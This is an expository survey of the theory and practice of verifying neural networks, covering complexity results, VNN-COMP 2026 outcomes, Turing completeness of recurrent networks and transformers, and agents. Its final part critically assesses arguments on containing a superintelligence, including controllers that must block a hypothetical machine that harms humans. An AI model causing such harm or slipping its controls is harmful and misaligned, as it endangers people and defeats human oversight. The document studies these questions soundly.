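The first half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with three terms, and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. A network can represent such a formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

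- **NOT a** is 1 − a.
- **a OR b OR c** is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- **AND** is the sum of the clauses' outputs. With m clauses, the sum is m only if every clause outputs 1.

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the network can output m exactly when the formula can be satisfied. But a network also accepts fractions. If every input is ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1½, every clause outputs 1, and every formula seems satisfiable. Katz and colleagues had added a check that was meant to accept only values close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it accepts everything in between as well. Their replacement is

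ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) − ½,

which is 0 if a is 0 or 1, and not otherwise. The verifier then has to find an input for which every check gives 0 and the sum is m, so a fast verifier would also solve 3SAT quickly. Katz and colleagues repaired this step differently in a longer version of their article.

The second half shows that anyone given evidence of a violation can check it quickly. The original proof used the violating input as the evidence, to be checked by running the network on it, but did not rule out that every such input has too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of on and off units, which is short and lets linear programming find a violating input.

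Sälzer and Lange first showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that reachability remains NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer, and also for networks whose weights and constants take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). The problem becomes easy if there is a fixed limit on the number of ReLU units, because this also limits the number of activation patterns.

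Particular instances can still be easy. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random 3SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

### Smooth activation functions

Some networks use the *sigmoid*, which turns a number z into e^z/(e^z + 1), a value between 0 and 1. Its graph is a smooth curve, so splitting the region into smaller pieces never gives an exactly linear formula. A verifier can still enclose the curve between straight lines, which fit more closely on smaller pieces.

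Suppose the condition is that the network's output never exceeds a limit c in a bounded region of inputs. If the largest output is below c, dividing the region into small enough pieces will eventually give a proof. If it is above c, searching through inputs will eventually find a violation. If it is exactly c, both methods may run forever, because calculating more digits can show that two numbers are different but not that they are equal.

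Whether some other method always works depends on an old question in logic. Alfred Tarski proved that statements about the real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and comparison have a decision procedure, and he asked whether one still exists when the exponential function is added. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that Tarski's question is equivalent to whether verification is decidable for networks that may use ReLU, the sigmoid and two related functions.

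In 1996 Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that Tarski's procedure exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, this conjecture from the 1960s is that the exponential function creates no algebraic relations between numbers except those that follow from its basic laws, such as e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b. In *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) also assumed the conjecture but reached the result in a new way. They gave explicit axioms that prove or refute every such statement, so a program can search for the proof.

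The conjecture is still open. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026) relies on a weaker version that has been proved, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) describes Tarski's question as unsettled.

This matters little in practice, because the difficulty lies in borderline cases. Isac and colleagues note that if the answer may be wrong by a small fixed tolerance, the problem is decidable and NP-complete, much like the ReLU problem. *Verisig* (2018) proves that even without a tolerance, the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the parameters.

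### The 2026 competition

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a condition and a time limit, which averaged about 140 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 tasks (94%), proving the condition in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

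These were the winner's results on six of the 24 sets of tasks:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per task | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
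| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Verification tools have improved a great deal. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, some tasks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 tasks within the time limit.

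The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every task for VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, but only 62% of those for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 tasks let only a single pixel change, while the transformer tasks let every pixel change and involve more complicated functions than ReLU. The designers of the transformer tasks had also removed the easy ones.

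Even VGG-16 is small compared with language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and the open-weight model Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The sentence tasks do use a language model, but only to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The proofs cover only the 4,000-parameter network that classifies these lists, not the language model that produces them.

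A tool gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers recorded 1,135 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 955 came from Agate, an early prototype in which a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples. The total combines false proofs with faulty counterexamples, so it does not show how many proofs were unsound. Vibecheck and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, had no such answers. The winner had one, on a set of tasks that its own team had designed with hidden counterexamples to catch unsound tools.

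Wrong proofs are also harder to detect than wrong counterexamples. The organisers checked a counterexample by running the network on it, but they accepted a claimed proof unless there was a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner, and received full points. Those proofs may be correct, but the task designers had removed most of the tasks with known counterexamples, and they warn that this set may fail to expose unsound tools. Another tool, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches near those that give the most extreme outputs, and can report that a condition holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as unsound, but the tool earned points for 204 of them.

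Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to supply proofs that another program can check. Until then, the verifier itself belongs to the trusted base.

### Certificates that hold with high probability

*Randomised smoothing* gives a statistical guarantee without analysing the network's weights. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out its standard form in 2019. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer.

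Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network would answer "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. The three researchers proved that "cat" remains the majority answer for every picture within a distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Changing the picture slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the share of "cat" answers cannot fall to half within this distance.

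The exact value of p is unknown, so the program estimates it from a sample. If the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "cat", then by the rule of three from the previous section, p is above 0.997 with 95% confidence. The rule requires independent samples, and these are independent because the program generates the noise itself. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, the distance is about 0.5 × 2.75, or 1.37. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a distance of 1.37 covers a change of about 6/255 in every value at once.

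Researchers usually require a higher confidence level, such as 99.9%. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the network. Adding more noise can increase the certified distance, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. The method works for networks too large for the exact verifiers, but it requires running the network many times for each answer.

### Rounding errors

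Most verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same terms in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network, and both may differ from the real-number result.

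In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding errors can undermine a proof about a neural network. They constructed pictures that a network misclassified because of rounding, although a verifier had wrongly certified that no such pictures existed.

The competition has also had trouble with rounding. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the task's constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a condition while another refuted it, and both could count as right. In 2026, the organisers required the input to lie exactly in the permitted region and recalculated the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but the counterexample no longer counted against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that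 the verdict in borderline cases still depends on the software and hardware.

One remedy is to prove that the output stays within the limit by a margin greater than the largest possible rounding error. The verifier must also account for rounding in its own calculations. PyRAT does so when it runs on an ordinary processor, but its developers do not claim this for its faster calculations on graphics processors.

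Rounding makes every question about a network decidable in principle, even one with sigmoids, because a computer can represent only finitely many inputs. An ACAS Xu network with five 32-bit inputs has at most 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, possible input combinations, far too many to try.

### Specifying what a picture shows

The developer of a driverless car would like to prove that its camera system reports a pedestrian whenever one is in the picture. But nobody has a formula that determines which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. Bollig makes the same point about recognising dogs and adds that if people could write such a formula, they would probably not need a neural network.

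Most proofs about image classifiers start from a picture that a person has labelled. They show that the network's answer stays the same if every pixel changes by at most a small amount, such as 2/255 of the full brightness range. This property, called *local robustness*, protects against an attacker who makes changes that small to the picture. If the picture shows a pedestrian, the proof does not cover a new picture of the same pedestrian one step to the left, since many pixels would change by much more than 2/255.

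A robust network can also be inaccurate. A network that answers "no pedestrian" for every picture is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. One network in the competition, trained to be robust to changes of 2/255, classified 83.5% of small test pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A network of the same design, trained for changes of 8/255, classified 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. The verifier ran out of time on some pictures, so the true share of correct and robust answers may be slightly higher than the certified figures.

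Researchers have tried to specify more realistic changes. One set of tasks in the competition covers pictures of indoor objects as the camera moves by tiny amounts, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Others use a second neural network to generate the pictures, such as handwritten digits that slant by different amounts or a road with a vehicle at a chosen distance. A proof then covers every picture that the second network can produce from a range of settings. The proof cannot establish that these pictures resemble what a real camera would record, so that has to be assumed.

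Specifying changes to text is no easier. For the sentence tasks, the designers reworded each sentence without changing its meaning, converted all the versions into lists of numbers, and used the smallest box containing them as the region. The box may leave out other rewordings. It also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be inputs that no user could type.

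Specifications are more useful when the inputs are physical quantities. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can state what the network should advise in a given range of situations. Other competition tasks concern small networks that are meant to certify that a controller keeps a machine within safe limits. Each task gives a condition that must hold for every state of the machine within fixed bounds, not just near a few examples. The competition's winner proved six of the twelve conditions and found counterexamples to the other six. The networks had at most about 4,000 parameters, and the proofs depend on an accurate model of how the machine moves.

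The developer of the driverless car can use the same approach for part of the system, by stating and perhaps proving that the controller brakes whenever the camera system reports a pedestrian within a certain distance. The developer still has to estimate from tests on real roads how often the camera system fails to report a pedestrian.

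## Verifying models that run in a loop, write step by step or use tools

A feed-forward network always halts because its input passes through each layer once. Many other models reuse their own output. A *recurrent* network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries some numbers, its *state*, from each step to the next. A chatbot adds each piece of text it writes to the conversation and runs again on the result. An agent acts on the results of its earlier actions. Such models can run for any number of steps. If their memory is also unlimited, they can carry out any computation, and questions about what they will eventually do become undecidable.

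### A stack stored in one number

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the early 1990s, with a full proof in 1995, that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine. They stored the machine's endless tape in the digits of a few numbers, because a network has a fixed number of units and cannot use a separate one for each square of the tape.

A *stack* is a list of bits in which a machine can only read, add or remove the top one. To store a stack as a fraction in base 4, write each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3, starting from the top. A stack with 1 on top and 0 below it becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16, and an empty stack is 0. The stack operations are then simple arithmetic on the fraction v, as Bates (2026) explains in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*:

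- **Push** a bit a by replacing v with (v + 2a + 1)/4. Pushing 1 onto 13/16 gives 61/64.
- **Read** the top bit by comparing v with a threshold. If the bit is 1, v is at least 3/4, and if it is 0, v is below 1/2. ReLU(4v − 2) − ReLU(4v − 3) returns the right bit in both cases.
- **Pop** the top bit a by replacing v with 4v − 2a − 1. This turns 61/64 back into 13/16.

The encoding uses only the digits 1 and 3 to leave a gap between 1/2 and 3/4. A ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, so the network cannot separate two cases whose codes come arbitrarily close together. This would happen in ordinary binary, where 0.0111… approaches 0.1 as more 1s are added.

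Two stacks can replace a tape. One holds the squares to the left of the head and the other holds the rest, each with the square nearest the head on top. To move the head, the network pops a bit from one stack and pushes it onto the other.

The network also has to choose the right instruction. For each state of the machine, it has a unit that outputs 1 if the machine is in that state and 0 otherwise. If s and t are each 0 or 1, ReLU(s + t − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, so a unit can detect a combination such as "state 5 and top bit 1". Let d be the output of such a detector and u the new stack value that its instruction would produce. Then ReLU(u + d − 1) equals u if d is 1, and 0 if d is 0. The network adds these values for all the instructions, and only the right one contributes. According to *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019), Siegelmann and Sontag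 needed 10m + 30 units for a machine with m states.

### Does the network ever accept an input?

No checker can determine, for every recurrent network, whether the network accepts at least one input sequence. For any program p and input x, we can build a network that simulates p on x. Each input item, whatever it is, advances the simulation a little further, and the network accepts if p has halted by the time the input ends. If p halts on x, the network accepts every long enough sequence; otherwise it accepts none. The checker would therefore decide the halting problem, which is impossible. The question is still semi-decidable, because a program can try all input sequences until the network accepts one.

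Bollig proves the same result by a reduction from a puzzle that Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946, rather than by simulating a machine. Each letter stands for a pair of bit strings. For example, the letter a might stand for 1 and 11, and b for 110 and 10. The puzzle is to decide whether some sequence of letters makes the first strings, joined together, equal the second strings joined together. Here the sequence ab works, because both joined strings are 1110.

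Bollig's network reads a sequence of letters and stores each side of the puzzle as a fraction. A new bit u turns the fraction f into (f + u)/2, so after ab both fractions are 7/16. The network accepts if and only if the two fractions are equal, so it accepts some sequence exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Two different long strings can give nearly equal fractions, so the proof needs exact arithmetic. An exercise in the same notes shows that the question becomes decidable if the units that store the state can output only 0 or 1, because the network then has finitely many states.

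### Networks only four units wide

A verifier normally checks a whole region of inputs, such as a box, but the stack code uses only fractions whose digits are all 1 or 3, and these are scattered points with gaps between them. Most points in a box encode no tape, and a network that starts from one of them might reach the target by accident. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) solved this problem in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. They studied a fixed ReLU network that has at most four units in each layer, takes four numbers and returns four numbers, and runs repeatedly on its own output.

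One of the numbers stores the tape to the left of the head, another stores the machine's state and the rest of the tape, and a third is working space. The fourth is a warning flag that rises above 0 as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit and never decreases afterwards. The target region requires the flag to be 0, so an invalid starting point can't produce a false "yes".

The difficulty of finding out whether any point in a starting box leads to the target depends on the limit on the number of repetitions:

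| Limit on repetitions | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| T, written as T tally marks | NP-complete |
| T, written in ordinary digits | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable; a procedure can confirm every "yes" |

The notation matters because computer scientists measure difficulty against the length of the question, and a limit of a million repetitions takes only seven digits to write. *NEXP-complete* problems are the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Researchers have proved that no method always solves such a problem in polynomial time, which is widely believed but unproved for NP-complete problems.

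A single network can simulate a universal machine, with the program and its input encoded in the starting point. The question is therefore undecidable even for one fixed network if the starting point can vary, just as it is for the Game of Life, where the rule is fixed and the starting pattern varies.

The simulation requires exact arithmetic. Each move of the head multiplies a number by 4, so 50 moves magnify an initial error by a factor of about 10³⁰. Bournez and colleagues expect verification to be easier for networks that never magnify differences, a restriction some designers already impose in training, but they have not proved this. Their theorem also does not establish how often networks produced by ordinary training are hard to verify.

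### Transformers that write intermediate text

Language models are *transformers*. They split text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and pass them all through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* updates each position with information from other positions, weighted by a learned measure of relevance. To write a reply, the model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again. It can therefore use intermediate text that it writes before its answer, often called a *chain of thought*, as memory.

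The model can't erase what it has written, so instead of a tape it keeps a log. Each entry records one step of the simulated machine: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. To find the symbol now under the head, the model

1. works out the head's position from the previous position and the last move;
2. searches the log for the most recent step at which the head was there;
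3. takes the symbol written at that step, or the original input symbol if there was no such step.

Bates's software builds a transformer of this kind, following a 2021 design by Colin Wei, Yining Chen and Tengyu Ma. It calculates the weights from the machine's instruction table, without training. For a machine with six states that checks whether brackets match, the transformer represents each step with 59 numbers and has ten attention layers, seven of which search the log.

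The designer must choose a maximum number of steps in advance. Here it is 100, so the transformer stores each position in seven binary digits. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction in which the number of layers and their width grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so raising the limit adds little to the transformer's size.

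Other proofs remove the limit. Early ones assumed *hard attention*, which ignores all positions except the best matches, while real models use *softmax* attention, which gives every position some weight. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that softmax transformers can carry out any computation if they write intermediate text. Bates reports that Qian Li and Yuyi Wang showed in 2025 that even a transformer of fixed size and precision is enough, if the stretch of text it can see is as long as the computation's memory. It is undecidable whether these idealised models will ever finish a reply, because a model can simulate p on x and finish only if p halts.

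### One pass over a text of any length

Questions about a transformer can be undecidable even if it never reads its own output. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied *encoders*, which read a whole text once and accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. They asked whether a given encoder accepts any text. Many verification problems have this form. For example, verifying that a filter accepts only messages in which every key is followed by a value means checking whether it accepts any message that breaks this rule.

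An encoder does a limited amount of work on any one text, but the text can be long enough to contain a complete record of a computation, which the encoder only has to check. In the proof, the text lists coloured tiles row by row, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The encoder works out the row and column of each tile and uses attention to look up its neighbours. It accepts if all neighbours match and the first and last tiles are the required ones. It is undecidable whether any such arrangement exists, because the rows can represent successive configurations of a Turing machine.

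The result depends on the precision of the arithmetic and on the length of the text:

| Precision | Length of text | Does the encoder accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| unlimited | unlimited | undecidable |
| grows with the logarithm of the text's length | unlimited | undecidable |
| fixed number of bits | unlimited | decidable, but at least as hard as every NEXP problem if the encoder can mark positions in any way |
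| unlimited | at most n tokens | NP-complete if n is in tally marks, NEXP-complete if n is in digits |

An encoder that uses a fixed number of bits can distinguish only a limited number of situations. If it accepts a very long text, it also accepts a shorter version with some stretch cut out. So if the encoder accepts anything, it accepts some text whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size. A program can in principle try all texts up to that length.

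The undecidability and hardness proofs use hard attention, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether they carry over to softmax.

### What finite precision and finite context change

Real models do not meet the assumptions of the undecidability proofs. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) notes that Siegelmann and Sontag assumed unlimited numerical precision and unlimited steps. A standard 64-bit number holds only about 26 base-4 digits. Bates found that 64-bit arithmetic supports only nine reliable stack pops in a faster, base-40 version of their network, enough to check eight brackets.

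A language model also has a *context window*, a limit on how much text it can take into account. A fixed vocabulary and a fixed window allow only finitely many inputs, and each run either ends or fills the window. If the software drops old text to make room, a run may go on forever, but it can pass through only finitely many states. Questions about a real model are therefore decidable, as they are for any program with a fixed amount of memory. If the software picks tokens at random, a verifier can treat each random choice as an extra input.

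This is a correct reply to anyone who says that the halting problem makes it impossible to verify a language model. It does not provide a usable method. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of inputs of exactly 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a computer that tried a trillion inputs every second would need more than 10⁴⁵⁰ years to try every input of 100 tokens. For inputs of a million tokens, the number of possibilities has about 4.7 million digits.

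Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its output may, in the worst case, need as many runs as there are inputs. A verifier with access to the weights can do better. Tools for feed-forward networks, for example, can check many inputs at once. The hardness results for fixed precision rule out a method that is fast for every transformer, but they don't show that any particular model is hard to verify. At present the practical obstacles are the size of the models and the lack of exact specifications for what they should write.

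### Agents are ordinary programs with a model inside

An agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, often called a *harness*. The harness sends text to the model, reads the reply, and carries out any action the reply specifies, such as running a command or opening a file. It then adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

Files remove the context window's limit on computation. Suppose an agent keeps a Turing machine's tape in files. At each step, the prompt needs to contain only the machine's instruction table, its current state and the symbol under the head. The model outputs the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, and the harness updates the files. The table of a universal machine fits easily into a prompt, so a model with a small window can direct a computation of any size that storage allows. In practice, an agent would write a program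 and run it, and its behaviour would then include whatever that program does.

The earlier reduction about deleting a file therefore works for agents too. A user could give an agent the task "Simulate program p on input x, and when the simulation ends, delete accounts.db." An agent that always follows its instructions correctly and never runs out of storage will delete the file if and only if p halts on x. So even for one fixed agent of this kind, no procedure can determine, for every task, whether it will ever delete the file.

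Both conditions are idealisations. Real models make mistakes, and one wrong symbol can ruin a long simulation. Their storage is also finite, which makes the question decidable in principle, but a disk has far too many possible states to check. An agent that can rent more storage has no fixed limit.

A verifier also has to account for everything the tools can reach. A web page may change between two visits, and another person may edit a file while the agent is working. A proof about the agent needs a description of how these things can behave, and that description becomes part of the trusted base. Verifying an agent is therefore at least as hard in general as verifying ordinary software, and it also involves a large neural network whose weights were learned. A proof about one agent with a particular set of tools may still be possible, as it is for individual programs.

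### Verifying transformer programs

Some researchers avoid the size of real transformers by studying a simple programming language, C-RASP, that expresses the kinds of rules that transformers can learn. A C-RASP program counts how many positions so far satisfy a condition and compares the counts. For example, it can check whether square brackets match with four rules:

- count the opening brackets so far;
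- count the closing brackets so far;
- report a violation wherever there are more closing brackets than opening ones;
- accept if there has been no violation and the two counts are equal.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presented the first automatic verifier for transformer programs. The verifier translates them into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and passes the result to an existing model checker, Kind2. The checker can prove that two programs accept exactly the same strings, however long, or find a string on which they differ.

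The researchers combined the verifier with a search that learns programs from examples. For matching brackets, examples alone produced a program that classified 99.5% of new test strings correctly. To get an exact result, they supplied a correct program as the specification. Whenever Kind2 found a string on which the learned program and the specification differed, they added that string to the examples. After 21 rounds, which took about 28 seconds of searching and 42 of checking, the learned program was provably equivalent to the specification. The method succeeded within a 300-second limit for 15 of 18 sets of strings, most of them simple ones such as "more a's than b's".

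These proofs cover inputs of unlimited length, which the usual verifiers for feed-forward networks do not. But they are about small C-RASP programs, and there is no practical way yet to translate an ordinary trained transformer into one. The verifier also does not handle intermediate text. Even for C-RASP, it is undecidable in general whether a program accepts at least one string, so the verifier must sometimes fail to answer. Because C-RASP describes softmax transformers, this also suggests that softmax attention would not make the encoder question decidable.

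### Translating a transformer into a weighted automaton

Agarwal and colleagues proposed translating the transformer itself into a *weighted automaton*, a machine with finitely many states and a number on each transition. To score a string, the automaton multiplies the numbers along each path that fits the string and adds the products. Researchers have long had methods for comparing and analysing such machines.

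The translation first turns attention into a recurrent calculation. Attention computes a weighted average, which a network can calculate step by step by keeping running totals of the weights and the weighted values. The weights depend on the last token, which the construction treats as known from the start. A network that reads from left to right would need separate totals for each token that might come last.

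The next step is to fill in a table with a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. Each entry is the transformer's output on the row's string followed by the column's string. A standard calculation then extracts an automaton from the table. If the table has a simple enough structure, the automaton matches the transformer exactly on strings up to the chosen length. Otherwise it only approximates the transformer, and a property proved for the automaton may not hold for the transformer unless the proof allows for the error.

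The table's size is the main obstacle. With 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of only two, it has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, or more than 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The theory covers transformers with a single attention layer, and Agarwal and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real model.

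## Judging the arguments that AI safety cannot be verified

Nobody can yet verify a large language model as a whole, and some researchers argue that mathematics rules it out for good. Most of their arguments contain a correct theorem, but the conclusion often goes further than the theorem does. Four questions help to find the gap:

1. Which class of systems does the theorem cover? It may be all programs, all neural networks of some kind, or only systems that somebody might build.
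2. Which property does it concern, and does anyone have an exact definition of that property?
3. Which kind of checker does it rule out? It matters whether the checker must always answer, how fast it must be, and whether it can read the system's code or weights.
4. Does the conclusion concern every system in the class, or one particular system?

### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known argument concerns a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) considers the best case, in which people have already defined harm precisely. To contain the machine, a controller must work out whether the machine's program, R, will harm people when it receives D, a description of the state of the world. The controller must then block R if it will cause harm and let it run otherwise.

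Suppose a checker Harm(R, D) always gives the right answer. For any Turing machine T and input I, consider this program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

T cannot hurt anyone by itself, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T halts on I, so Harm would decide the halting problem. This is the same reduction as the earlier one about deleting accounts.db, and it correctly shows that no checker can be right about harm for every program and every input.

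To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program, that its input may contain any program, and that its language includes an instruction that harms people. These assumptions are not enough to make it undecidable whether a particular machine will harm people. A machine that simulates whatever program it receives and never uses the harmful instruction satisfies all three, and it is harmless by their own premise that a simulated Turing machine cannot hurt anyone. The question becomes undecidable for one fixed machine only if that machine would also carry out a task such as "simulate T on I, then harm people", which designers would try to prevent.

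The paper also defines containment more strictly than usual. A controller that blocks every harmful run and a few harmless ones does not meet the definition, although most people would say that it contains the machine. The paper discusses isolating a superintelligence completely, but objects that people would then lose its benefits. The theorem does not rule out the many controllers between complete isolation and a perfect controller.

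Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the reply that engineers could build only what they can verify. They answer that verification works for highly restricted programs, such as train schedulers, whereas a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. The proofs of 2026 weaken this answer. Programmers wrote both the xv6 kernel and Signal's encryption library in Turing-complete languages, and the proof that xv6 protects its own memory holds even if a user replaces the command shell with another program. Neither system is anything like a superintelligence, but using a Turing-complete language did not prevent the proofs.

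Alfonseca and colleagues also illustrated the difficulty with about 40 five-state Turing machines that nobody had been able to prove would halt or run forever. The busy beaver collaboration has since determined whether each one halts. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use phones every day without proof that they are safe, and that we cannot use computability theory to determine whether the same confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence.

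In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any formal system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable ways. But as in the simulator example, a system's ability to carry out any computation does not by itself make its safety undecidable.

### Systems that halt by construction

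In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can determine, for every AI model, whether it always behaves as intended. They assume that somebody has written the intention as a *judge*, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" or "false". Because the undecidability result concerns arbitrary models, they recommend building models for which the question is decidable.

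The first requirement is that the system always halts. Feed-forward networks already do, and a language model does if the software cuts off its reply after a fixed number of tokens. An agent that calls the model in a loop may still run forever, so the loop also needs a limit on its iterations. If every input has L bits, a checker could then run the model and the judge on all 2^L inputs. This would show whether the judge accepts every output, but it would take far too long. A design that needs less computation runs the judge on each output during use and replaces any output it rejects with a harmless default, so the combined system produces only outputs that the judge accepts.

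This design works for any model that halts, provided the judge halts too. Melo and colleagues go too far, however, when they write that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable, because that also requires a limit on the length of the input. For example, a program that receives a number n and simulates another program for n steps always stops, but whether it reports a halt for some n is undecidable, because that is the halting problem. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a goal whose value falls over time, so that stopping eventually becomes the best option. This guarantees halting only if the system really pursues that goal, which is what the check was supposed to establish. A counter in the surrounding software can stop the system whatever goal it pursues.

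A developer can easily guarantee that a system halts, but halting achieves little on its own. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

### Sound, complete and fast

Other arguments do not rely on the halting problem. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no checker can be sound, complete and *tractable*, even for networks that always halt. Tractable means that the checker's running time grows no faster than polynomially with the size of the system. A checker can have any two of these properties. Exact solvers are sound and complete but sometimes very slow. Interval methods are sound and fast but fail to certify some safe systems. A checker that calls every system aligned is complete and fast, but it is useless because it also approves misaligned systems.

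This trilemma follows from the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but that no method can always find quickly. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* notes that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, though the question is still open. Agarwal agrees that undecidability does not apply to deployed language models, which are finite.

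Agarwal's second proof is meant to work even if P = NP. A fast checker can try only finitely many inputs, so two systems may agree on all of them even though one is aligned and the other is not. In the example, a classifier receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only when x falls between those values, so a checker that never tries such an x cannot tell them apart. But a checker that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. The second proof therefore applies to black-box testing and not to tools that read a network's weights.

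Agarwal's own experiment used such a tool to test a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units, which was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. Interval analysis proved this for a smaller square covering 49% of the region, without having to try the infinitely many inputs in that square one by one. For squares covering 64% or more, the tool returned "inconclusive". An exact method could easily have settled the rest. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest output there is at a corner.

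If P ≠ NP, no fast and exact method can verify every ReLU network. A developer may still get an exact answer for a particular network, as the winner of the 2026 competition did on 94% of the tasks.

Agarwal advises anyone who makes a safety claim to specify which of the three properties they gave up, which inputs the claim covers and what it leaves out. This advice does not depend on the second proof. For example, OpenAI stated that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. That figure was accurate for an internal set of tests, but it sets no limit on the model's behaviour outside that set.

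### Higher stakes and harder checks

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) combines the difficulty of checking with a prediction about how AI will develop. A more capable system can do more damage, so society will tolerate fewer failures. Checking also becomes harder as systems become more complex. Beyond some level of capability, people would therefore need a guarantee that would take too much computation to obtain.

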